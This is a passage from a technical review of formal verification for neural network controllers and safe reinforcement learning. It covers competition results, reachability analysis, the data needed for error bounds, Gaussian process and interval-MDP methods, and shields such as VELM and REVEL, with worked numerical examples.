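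The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool named SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for alpha-beta-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, simple methods can evidently find most of the violations in these benchmarks, but not most of the proofs.

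### How far one-step verification has come

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the competition's main track. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of them. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%, and PyRAT was third with 79%. These results cover several kinds of network:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Solved by the best tool |
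|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Controller for taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Nine tools solved every instance for the taxiing controller, which has 203,000 parameters. The quadrotor benchmark has only 275 parameters, but alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools that proved any of its 68 true properties. Its input regions are whole rings of the state space, which are probably harder to bound than a small neighbourhood of one state. The quadrotor and certificate benchmarks also build the system's dynamics into the network. This lets a one-step tool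 check the controller and the system together over one step, provided that network layers can represent the dynamics.

A verifier is software and can be wrong. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one incorrect result for alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts include invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are unsafe networks declared safe. Rounding is one source of error. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their implementation did not guarantee soundness because it used floating-point arithmetic. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and optimisation, without attempting a sound proof, yet it correctly classified 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. A correct verdict is therefore not evidence that the method is sound. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require verifiers to output proofs with their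 verdicts.

Marzari and colleagues note that exactly mapping the regions where a policy chooses bad actions is even harder than computing a yes-or-no answer. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate method PREMAP mapped 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. On a harder aircraft task, PREMAP took 656 seconds to map 79%.

### Following the loop over many steps

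None of the ACAS Xu properties establfor certain that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That depends on how both aircraft move after each advisory, so proving it requires *reachability analysis*. The verifier starts with the set of permitted starting states and bounds the actions the network can choose there. It then uses the system's dynamics to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets up to the chosen horizon contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over that horizon.

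Errors in the bounds accumulate because each step starts from a set that is already too large. In the example, suppose x starts between −0.1 and 0.1. One step of interval propagation without splitting multiplies the width of the range by 1.6. The upper bound grows to 0.16, 0.26, 0.41, 0.66 and then 1.05, so the proof fails at the fifth step. But x actually shrinks at every step, and its magnitude is at most 0.008 by the fifth.

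Splitting the range afresh at every step changes the growth factor. With k equal pieces on each side of zero, the factor is 0.6 + 0.5/k:

| Pieces in total | Growth per step | Steps the method can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 1.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.85 | No limit |
| 20 | 0.65 | No limit |

A modest improvement in precision can therefore extend a proof from 24 steps to any number of steps. The four-piece calculation on the full range is also enough to cover every later step, because it shows that a state between −1 and 1 always moves to another state in that range. Certificates generalise this idea and remove the need to follow the system step by step.

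The shape of the sets causes another error in systems with several state variables. Suppose the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier stores every set as an upright box. The smallest upright box that encloses a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true set has not grown.

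Better tools store more flexible sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can follow curved and tilted boundaries. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small error interval. The calculation can then track how different quantities depend on the same starting values, as linear relaxation did within one step. Splitting the starting set also helps, but halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

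If the dynamics model is also a neural network, a verifier can chain copies of the controller and the dynamics model and treat the result as one deep network. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) verifies its controllers this way. A proof for 50 steps involves 50 copies of each network, so short horizons are much easier to verify. The paper concentrates on training controllers for which longer proofs succeed.

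Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions also depend on an internal state that summarises earlier observations. The verifier must therefore bound this state too. Marzari and colleagues warn that such bounds may include states that no real history could produce. The resulting counterexamples can be spurious.

### Closed-loop results

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results for neural controllers connected to a system. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with 23 instances in all. Between them, the tools proved 14, found violations in seven, and left two unsettled in the form stated. Some of the results were:

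| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 neurons | 50 | Proved by three tools |
| Satellite-style attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | Proved in 3 to 7 seconds by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | Proved by two tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | Proved by two tools |
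| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | Not settled |

Results on the quadrotor varied widely by method. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its width.

The docking controller, trained with reinforcement learning, looked stable in simulation, but the reachable set CORA computed "explodes over time". Verification is difficult partly because the specification's speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove the requirement after the range of starting speeds was halved.

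CartPole is one of the hardest tasks for these verifiers, although it is the simplest standard task for learning algorithms. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second requirement covers 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to prove that the controller meets this requirement, and only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

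In the benchmark closest to ACAS Xu, tools check whether an aircraft that follows a network's vertical advice stays more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and descends. Tools proved safety for a starting descent of 19.5 feet per second, but found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the result depended on how the pilot responded. The full specification lets the pilot choose among several accelerations at each step, but the competition let tools fix a rule for the choice, such as always taking the middle value. A "verified" result here does not establish safety for every response the specification permits.

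The training method can make as much difference as the verifier. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the obstacle-avoidance property for a robot controller trained with standard reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds for a controller of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

These systems are far smaller than those that sample-efficient learners can now control. Sasaki and colleagues note that no controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and that the set of solved instances is essentially the same as in 2025. DR.Q's controller has well over a thousand neurons and controls simulated bodies with dozens of joints. A closed-loop proof today requires a small policy and a system with few state variables.

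All of these proofs also assume known equations for the system, sometimes with a small bounded disturbance. A tighter verifier leaves more room for error in those equations. In the one-number example, the four-piece interval proof bounds the next state by 0.85, so it still holds if the model is wrong by up to ε = 0.15. Linear bounds on the same controller give 0.6, so the proof holds for errors up to 0.4.

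## How much data a provable model of the system needs

The proofs at the end of the last section tolerate an error of 0.15 or 0.4 in the equation for the one-number system, but they do not establish that the equation is that accurate. If the model comes from data, its error bound ε must also come from data and whatever the engineer already knows about the system. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the gap between a fitted model and the true dynamics remains difficult to quantify. Some methods skip the model and use recorded runs directly, but a finite dataset still has to support a guarantee about situations that nobody recorded.

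### The largest error in the data

A common choice of ε is the largest difference between the model's predictions and the recorded transitions. This maximum alone does not bound the error at unseen states. In the one-number system with the hidden term 0.3x³, for example, recording more states between −0.1 and 0.1 would never raise ε above 0.0003, even though the error is larger outside that range.

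The largest error does support a statistical statement, provided that the engineer measures it on fresh transitions that played no part in fitting the model, and draws them independently from one distribution. Let q be the size of error that a fraction δ of all transitions from that distribution exceed. The largest of N test errors is below q only if all N of them are, which has probability (1 − δ)^N. So if

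(1 − δ)^N ≤ 0.05

the engineer can be 95% confident that at most a fraction δ of new transitions will exceed ε. The same formula gives the number of failure-free tests that any claimed failure rate δ requires, which is close to 3/δ. For δ = 0.001 it is 2,995.

### Confidence over many steps

A proof about a trajectory relies on the error bound at every step. If the bound fails with probability at most δ at each step, whatever happened before, it holds for t steps in a row with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. The safety theorem of VELM, a method covered in the next section, has this form. With δ = 0.001, a 200-step guarantee holds with probability of only about 0.82. Raising that to 0.999 requires a δ near 5 in a million, and the formula above then asks for about 600,000 failure-free samples:

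| Steps | Guarantee if δ = 0.001 | δ needed for a guarantee of 0.999 | Failure-free samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 20 in a million | 150,000 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 5 in a million | 600,000 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 2 in a million | 1.5 million |

A robot that makes 50 decisions a second records 600,000 transitions in 3 hours and 20 minutes. But consecutive transitions are nearly identical and do not count as independent samples, so collecting 600,000 independent samples takes longer.

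The formula for t steps also assumes a low failure rate in every state the system reaches, but the samples bound only the average failure rate over the states sampled. A model can be wrong every time in one rare state, and a policy that steers the system towards that state will encounter the error on every run. This is a realistic danger because a search through a learned model tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates.

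Testing whole runs avoids both problems. If the engineer treats each 200-step run as one sample and records only whether it was safe, then 2,995 independent runs without a failure bound the failure rate per run at 0.001, with 95% confidence. Those runs total 599,000 steps, so this approach does not reduce the amount of data needed, but the steps within a run no longer have to be independent. The result applies only to the policy that produced the runs, so any update to its weights requires a new set of runs.

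Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a more general version of this test, called the scenario approach. It allows for k violations among the N runs and for d parameters that the engineer fits to the same runs. The failure rate is at most δ, except with probability c, if

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(N − i) ≤ c

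where i runs from 0 to k + d − 1 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to (1 − δ)^N ≤ c. For 1,000 runs and c = 0.001, the best possible result is therefore a failure rate of at most 0.7%.

Prashant and Easwaran trained policies for CartPole and for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They compressed the states from 1,000 runs with an autoencoder, a network that reduces each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. In the compressed space they fitted a strict and a lenient boundary around the safe region, then continued training from starting points that led to states between the two boundaries. On CartPole, this narrowed the bounds on the probability of a violation from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15. Continuing ordinary training instead gave bounds of 0.21–0.43. On Ant, their method narrowed the bounds from 0.11–0.41 to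 0.09–0.18.

These bounds are informative, but they are weak guarantees because 0.15 still allows a violation in about one run in seven. They may also be too optimistic, since the simplified formula used to calculate them gives a failure rate of exactly zero when there are no violations and one parameter, while the full theorem gives 0.7%. The method also assumes that runs in service resemble runs in training, so the result would not apply if gusts were stronger than those in training.

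### Bounding the error between samples

A guarantee about every state needs an assumption that ties unseen states to seen ones. The most common one is a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast a quantity can change. If the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, a sample also bounds the error nearby. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use this to repair the practice of taking the largest error seen. Their bound is

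ε = e + L × b

where e is the largest error on the training data and b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest sample.

In the one-number system, the slope of 0.3x³ is at most 0.9 between −1 and 1, so L = 0.9. Eleven noise-free samples spaced 0.2 apart give e = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so ε = 0.39. The proof with linear bounds works for ε up to 0.4, so it succeeds. If all eleven samples lie between −0.1 and 0.1, e falls to 0.0003, but b rises to about 0.9 and ε to 0.81. The proof then fails, as it should with so little evidence about the outer states. Because the bound covers all states at once, it is no weaker after 200,000 steps than after one.

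The drawback is how many samples this needs. Suppose that each of d input variables ranges from 0 to 1 and the errors at the samples themselves are negligible. Keeping the error below ε then requires a sample within about ε/L of every point. That takes about L/ε samples along one axis and (L/ε)^d in the whole box. For L/ε = 10, the count is 100 in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve, which is the number of state variables in the quadrotor benchmark. At 50 transitions a second, collecting a million samples takes five and a half hours and collecting a trillion takes more than 600 years. Each action variable adds another dimension if the model has to hold for every action. Halving ε in six dimensions multiplies the count by 64.

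Engineers can reduce the number of samples by not covering every region equally. Knuth and colleagues trust the model only within a set distance of the training data, and their planner keeps the system inside that region with a margin of ε. They tested the method on learned models of a quadrotor with six state variables and an arm with seven joints. A planner that used the same models without the error bound could become unsafe.

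*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) samples densely near the edge of the safe set and sparsely inside it, where the system has more room for error. In the one-number example, the controller moves x = 1 to 0.6, which is 0.4 from the limit, but keeps x = 0 at 0, which is 1 from the limit. Samples can therefore be 2.5 times as far apart in the middle as near the edge. This can greatly reduce the number of samples, but that number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

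The guarantee is also only as reliable as the value used for L. Sometimes L can be derived from known physics. For example, a pendulum's angular acceleration contains the term (g/l) sin(angle), where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length of the rod. The slope of this term is never more than g/l, so an engineer can bound it by measuring the rod, without recording any transitions.

Estimating L from the data brings back part of the sample requirement, though less visibly. In the one-number system, samples between −0.1 and 0.1 show a slope of at most 0.009, a hundredth of the true maximum. Knuth and colleagues guard against this by sampling the whole trusted region. They compute the slope of the error between many random pairs of points and keep the steepest. They repeat this, fit the steepest slopes with a distribution that has an upper limit, and use a high estimate of that limit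 as L.

The planner needs three such constants. If each is large enough with probability ρ, the safety guarantee holds with probability at least ρ³, or 0.86 for ρ = 0.95. This probability does not fall over time, because whether the constants are large enough does not change. The stated confidence is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. The method also assumes a system without noise, because two records with the same input and different outputs would imply an infinite slope. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also objects that, when learning on real machines, the samples used to estimate L must themselves be safe to collect.

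### When the form of the equation is known

Knowing the form of the equation saves far more data than knowing L. A linear system with six state variables and two actions has 48 unknown constants. Each transition supplies six equations, so eight suitably varied, noise-free transitions determine the whole model. Covering the same eight dimensions with L/ε = 10 would take a hundred million transitions.

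A few samples suffice even with noise, if the noise has a known limit. Suppose the engineer knows that next x = ax + u + w, where the noise w is at most 0.01 in magnitude, but does not know a. One transition from x = 0.5 determines a to within 0.02, so a lies in an interval 0.04 wide. Any estimate from that interval predicts the next x to within 0.04, apart from the noise, for every x between −1 and 1.

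If the form is wrong, however, the same calculation gives a false guarantee. With the hidden term 0.3x³ and no disturbance on that step, the transition from x = 0.5 gives a factor between 1.155 and 1.195. Without control, the model would then predict that x = 1 moves to at most about 1.21, but it actually moves to 1.4. A second transition from x = 0.9 would give a factor of about 1.34, which is outside the first range and shows that the form is wrong. A few more samples than the equation needs can therefore provide a check on its form, if the system can safely visit states that are far enough apart.

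Some methods replace the single equation with a long list of candidate terms. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (2024) describes one that needs no Lipschitz constant but assumes an extensive dictionary of nonlinear functions. A longer dictionary is more likely to contain the terms that make up the true dynamics, but a friction effect outside it would still invalidate the proof.

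### Gaussian process bounds

Gaussian processes, which PILCO uses, need no list of terms. They rely on a *kernel*, a function that specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. If μ is the predicted mean at an input and σ its standard deviation, the error bound has the form

|true value − μ| ≤ βσ

and the difficulty lies in choosing β. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split the dynamics into a known model and an unknown error, which the Gaussian process learns. They use

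β = B + 4ν √(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here ν is the noise level and I measures how much information the recorded transitions could provide about the unknown function. B is an upper limit on that function's *norm* in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel can build. The norm is higher for functions that take larger values or vary more sharply. With probability 1 − δ, the bound holds for all states, all actions and any amount of data together, so this probability does not decay with the horizon either.

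With B = 2, ν = 0.1, I = 20 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4. An older formula, in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021), has a factor of 300 under the square root and gives a β of about 1,400 with the same inputs and 50 data points. An interval that wide is useless, which helps to explain why many implementations simply set β to 2, 3 or 4.

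Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural controller for a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and 50 data points were enough to enlarge the region that the method classified as safe. By comparison, a grid with ten values each for angle, speed and torque would have 1,000 points. But they fixed the confidence parameter β at 2, which they acknowledge gives high confidence for each state separately, not for all states jointly.

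*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested this shortcut on 100 random functions with norm 10, for which the formula above would give a β of more than 10. For each function, it fitted Gaussian processes to 10,000 sets of 100 noisy samples and checked whether the function stayed within 2σ of the mean everywhere. On average, the function left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 fits, with large differences between functions. The samples covered only a quarter of the interval on which the bound was checked, but a uniform bound has to hold on the rest too.

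The next part of the experiment used SafeOpt, an algorithm that can tune a controller by trying only settings whose lower confidence bound meets a safety threshold. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

The correct formula fixes the problem only if B is also correct. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive B from what they know about a machine, and report significant safety violations when B is too small. They prefer a Lipschitz constant combined with a limit on the noise, because both have a physical meaning. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm, and presents an algorithm that estimates the norm from data with a safety guarantee.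 This objection is reasonable when both constants must be estimated from data, but if one can be derived from physics, it is far more likely to be the Lipschitz constant.

Another option is to treat the true function as a random draw from the Gaussian process, which removes the need for B. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) advises against this where the safety guarantee has to be robust. The probability would then describe an imagined population of systems, and the actual machine might be an unusual member. The kernel's settings are another source of error because engineers usually fit them to the same data. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) addresses this by computing a range of plausible settings and a bound that covers all of them.

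### Intervals from transition counts

If a system has finitely many states and actions, an engineer can count transitions instead of fitting a function. The standard model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each unknown probability with an interval, which gives a robust MDP. They then plan for the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

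The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is exact for any number of trials. If an action leads to a crash in 20 of 1,000 trials, the estimated crash probability is 0.02, and the 95% interval runs from 0.012 to 0.031. With no crashes in 1,000 trials, the interval still extends to 0.0037.

All the intervals have to be correct at once. If each one is wrong with probability at most τ and there are ψ possible transitions, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. A grid of 225 cells with five actions has 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 possible transitions, so an overall confidence of 95% requires a τ of about 2 in ten million. The intervals widen slowly as τ shrinks, because their width depends on τ only through its logarithm. After 1,000 crash-free trials, the upper limit on the crash probability is 0.016 at this τ, compared with 0.0037 for a single interval at 95%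 confidence.

No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible. The method therefore needs to know in advance which transitions can occur, or to assume a minimum probability p_min for any transition that does. If p_min is 0.01 and the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 0.99, any other next state would have a probability below p_min, so the method can rule it out. In the 225-cell grid, this takes about 1,600 trials of an action that always has the same result. A fault with probability 0.001 would violate the assumption, and the method could wrongly rule it out. Allowing for such a fault would require a smaller p_min and therefore more trials.

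The method uses the intervals to compute an upper limit on the probability of an eventual violation from each state, assuming the safest policy and the worst transition probabilities. It then builds a shield that restricts the learner's choices to keep the total risk within a permitted level p. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy the shield permits is safe with probability at least 1 − p, both during and after training. The 95% confidence in the intervals does not decrease as the horizon grows. They also prove that, with exact calculation and under mild conditions, the shielded learner can earn at least as much reward as the best policy that is safe for every probability in the intervals. More data narrows the intervals, which gives the learner more choices.

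They tested the method on six simulated tasks:

| Task | States the shield tracks | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited use of the fast setting | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, randomly changing danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Grid, never touch a bomb | 225 | 0.5 |
| Grid, reach a medic soon after touching a bomb | 4,950 | 0.99 |
| Pacman, avoid the ghost | 4,624 | 0.95 |
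| Pacman with unreliable moves | 4,624 | 0.5 |

The Pacman shield does not track the coins that the player collects. The coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways (about 268 million), but under the rules of the game they do not affect how Pacman or the ghost moves. Using this structural knowledge removes most of the sampling without hiding any risk.

The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. In every task with enough data to build a shield from the intervals, the shield met the required safety level. With few samples, the shields were conservative and the agents earned less reward. In Pacman with unreliable moves, the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the requirement.

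The researchers also built shields from the best single estimates instead of intervals. These often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently fell below the required safety level, including in Pacman, because a sample can miss rare disasters. An action with a 5% chance of disaster causes none in ten trials about 60% of the time, and the shield would then treat it as harmless.

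Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is too few to confirm a 95% safety level, so the main support for the interval shields is the proof.

At 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the method would need 22.5 million transitions for the 225-cell grid, 45 times as many as the 500,000 decisions from which DR.Q learned to control a simulated humanoid. The samples also came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including moves straight towards the ghost. On a physical machine, many of those trials would cause the accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent.

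Interval MDPs can also approximate continuous systems, with each state representing a small cell of the state space. But as Samari and colleagues note, the number of cells typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million cells, and each needs its own transition counts.

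## Shields that keep the learner safe while it explores

The last section's interval method needed thousands of trials of every action, including actions that cause accidents. A learner on a real machine has to gather data without those accidents, using a policy that starts nearly random and keeps changing. Verifying every version of the policy network would take far too long, so a *shield* checks individual actions instead. If it cannot prove a proposed action safe, it substitutes one from a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and already trusted. The safety proof depends only on the model, the shield and the fallback controller, so it holds whatever action the network proposes.

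### One shielded decision

In the one-number system, next x = 1.1x + u + w, suppose the disturbance w is at most 0.05 and the fallback controller is u = −0.5x. From any x between −1 and 1, this controller moves the state to somewhere between −0.65 and 0.65, so it can keep x in range forever. Now suppose that x is 0.8 and the network proposes u = 0.3:

1. The model predicts 1.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.18. With the disturbance, the next state could be anywhere from 1.13 to 1.23.
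2. The shield checks whether this whole range lies between −1 and 1. It does not.
3. The shield applies the fallback action instead, u = −0.4, and the next state lies between 0.43 and 0.53.

If the network had proposed u = 0.05, the next state would have been between 0.88 and 0.98, and the shield would have let the action through.

Checking against the limits of −1 and 1 is enough here only because the fallback controller can recover from any state between them. Suppose instead that the motor can push by at most 0.08. From a positive x, the strongest push toward zero leads in the worst case to 1.1x − 0.08 + 0.05, which is no larger than x only if x is at most 0.3. Beyond 0.3, a run of bad disturbances can carry the system past the limit of 1 whatever the controller does. The shield therefore has to keep x between −0.3 and 0.3. This range is an *invariant set*, meaning that a system that starts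 inside it stays inside it under the fallback controller. If better data cut the error bound from 0.05 to 0.01, the set would widen to between −0.7 and 0.7, giving the learner more room to explore.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "post-shield" for a component that replaces actions. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses.

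### Choosing among actions proved safe

Justified Speculative Control (2018) is an early method of the second kind. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer start with differential equations for the machine and a controller that permits several actions in each state. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every sequence of permitted actions is safe. The prover also generates two checks to run during learning. The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof covers an action in the current state, and the *model monitor* tests whether the last observed transition agrees with the equations. If the transition agrees, the learner chooses only among permitted actions. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may "speculate" by trying any action.

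They tested this on adaptive cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. The learner used basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values instead of a neural network. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states:

| Learner | Training steps | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shield | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
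| With shield | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without shield | 1,000 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Without shield | 100,000 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

On steady following, the measure that matters most, the shielded learner did better after 1,000 steps than the unshielded one did after 100,000. But even the best shielded policy lost the leading car from 96% of starting states. The shield mostly replaced crashes with overcautious driving. According to the paper's text, the shield reduced the number of cases in which the car fell behind, but the paper's table shows a large increase.

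The guarantee no longer holds when the model is wrong, which may be when it is most needed. In a second test, the distance between the cars jumped by two units with a probability of 5%, a case the proof did not cover. The shielded policies still crashed from only three to seven starting states, compared with more than 10,500 for the unshielded ones.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The learner takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and discards a candidate as soon as an observed transition contradicts it. Discarding a candidate removes a restriction, so the learner sometimes chooses an action to rule one out. If one of the candidates is accurate, the system stays safe throughout.

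Suppose the candidate models for the one-number system have factors of 1.1 and 1.4. At x = 0.5 their predictions differ by 0.15, so one noise-free transition is enough to choose between them. At x = 0 their predictions are the same for every action, so the learner has to move before it can tell them apart. Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner eventually rules out all the wrong models, with probability 1, if every state has a safe action that would show each of them to be wrong. The state x = 0 does not meet this condition, although in practice the learner would soon leave it.

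The paper also gives procedures that change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle. In a cruise-control test where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration, the new method had no crashes over 1,000 episodes, compared with 204 under Justified Speculative Control, and it earned more reward. The shield and the learner helped each other here, but only because an engineer had put the right kind of model on the list.

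### Verifying a stand-in for the network

In both methods, the permitted actions come from a controller designed before learning began. A controller designed only for safety can block much of what a good policy would do. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma et al., 2020) introduces REVEL, which addresses this by updating the shield as the policy improves.

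REVEL pairs the neural network with a piecewise linear controller and an invariant set for that controller. The controller uses a different linear formula in each region of the state space. The network acts whenever its action leads back into the set under the worst-case model. Otherwise the linear controller acts. REVEL never has to verify the network itself. After a period of ordinary training, it fits a new piecewise linear controller that imitates the improved network as closely as possible while remaining provably safe. To get a better fit, it splits regions in two and gives each part its own formula.

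On ten simulated tasks, REVEL outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin. DDPG (a standard learner) and CPO (which limits violations only on average) both broke the safety requirement on eight of the ten. However, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time building shields, except on the two tasks with the simplest requirements. Anderson and colleagues also had to write a piecewise linear model and an initial safe controller for each system by hand.

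SPICE (2023) learns the model instead. According to *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, in which Wang and Zhu present a competing method, SPICE fits a neural network to recorded transitions and approximates it with a linear formula. It then works backwards from the safety limits to find a condition on the current action, and solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

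The recommended lookahead is only five steps because errors in the linear approximation accumulate, but five steps can be too few. In the first section's example with a weak motor, failure was already unavoidable eight steps before it happened, so a five-step check would detect it too late for any action to help.

### VELM: a formula, a simple controller and a tube of safe states

VELM, which Wang and Zhu published in 2024, covers the whole task instead of five steps. It repeats this loop:

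1. Run the current policy on the real system, behind the shield, and record the transitions.
2. Fit a formula for the dynamics to all the data.
3. Train the neural policy on the formula with Soft Actor-Critic.
4. Distil the network into a simple controller that is provably safe under the formula.
5. Compute the states that this controller can reach, and use them as the shield for the next round.

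Step 2 uses *symbolic regression*, which searches for an equation instead of adjusting the weights of a network. The search program, Operon, combines state variables, actions and constants using arithmetic, sine and cosine. For CartPole, Operon found that the new position is the old one plus 0.02 times the speed, which matches the physics for 0.02-second time steps. Its equations for the two speeds are longer and contain many fitted constants. Reachability tools can follow such equations over long horizons, whereas their bounds on a neural model quickly become too loose.

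VELM then widens every prediction into a range that extends ε in either direction, where ε is the largest prediction error on the recorded data. It fits a new formula only when an observed transition falls outside the predicted range.

**The simple controller.** Step 4 produces a *time-varying linear controller*, whose action at step t is

Kₜ s + bₜ

where s is the state, and each step has its own matrix Kₜ and offset bₜ. One linear formula would be a poor copy of a neural network, but a separate formula for each step can follow the network closely along the expected path. VELM chooses the numbers by minimising

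distance from the network's actions + λ × worst safety violation

The violation is the largest amount by which any reachable state computed by the tool Flow* exceeds a safety limit. The weight λ rises while there is a violation. Flow* provides no gradient, so VELM shifts the controller's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along random directions and compares the resulting violations. VELM stops when the violation is zero and the distance has settled.

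**The shield.** Flow* has computed sets S₀, S₁, … , S_H that contain every state the linear controller can reach at each step up to the horizon H, and every state in these sets is safe. Suppose the system is in state s at step t. If the network's action leads into one of the sets S₀ to Sₜ₊₁ for every error up to ε, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the shield finds the latest set Sᵢ that contains s and applies the linear controller's action for step i. The paper's pseudocode puts no upper limit on i, but the proof holds only if i is at most t.

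Wang and Zhu's central lemma states that this rule keeps the system safe if the true next state always lies within ε of the prediction. The proof shows by induction that at every step t, the state lies in one of S₀ to Sₜ. This is true at the start because S₀ contains all the starting states. If it is true at step t and the shield allows the network's action, the next state lies in one of S₀ to Sₜ₊₁ because the shield checked this before allowing the action. If the linear controller acts instead, from a state in Sᵢ, the next state lies in Sᵢ₊₁ because Flow* computed that set to contain every such outcome. In both cases, the statement is true at step t + 1.

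The one-number system shows how the shield can block safe actions. With ε = 0.05, starting states between −0.1 and 0.1, and the linear controller u = −0.5x at every step, the sets extend to 0.1, 0.11, 0.116 and so on, but never beyond 0.125. If the network proposes u = 0 at step 1, when x = 0.1, the next state could be 0.16, so the shield replaces the action with −0.05. The state x = 0.16 is safe, and the same controller could recover even from x = 1. VELM blocks the action because its shield covers only the states that the linear controller reaches from the starting states. This region shifts when the network finds a better path while training on the formula and the next linear controller imitates it.

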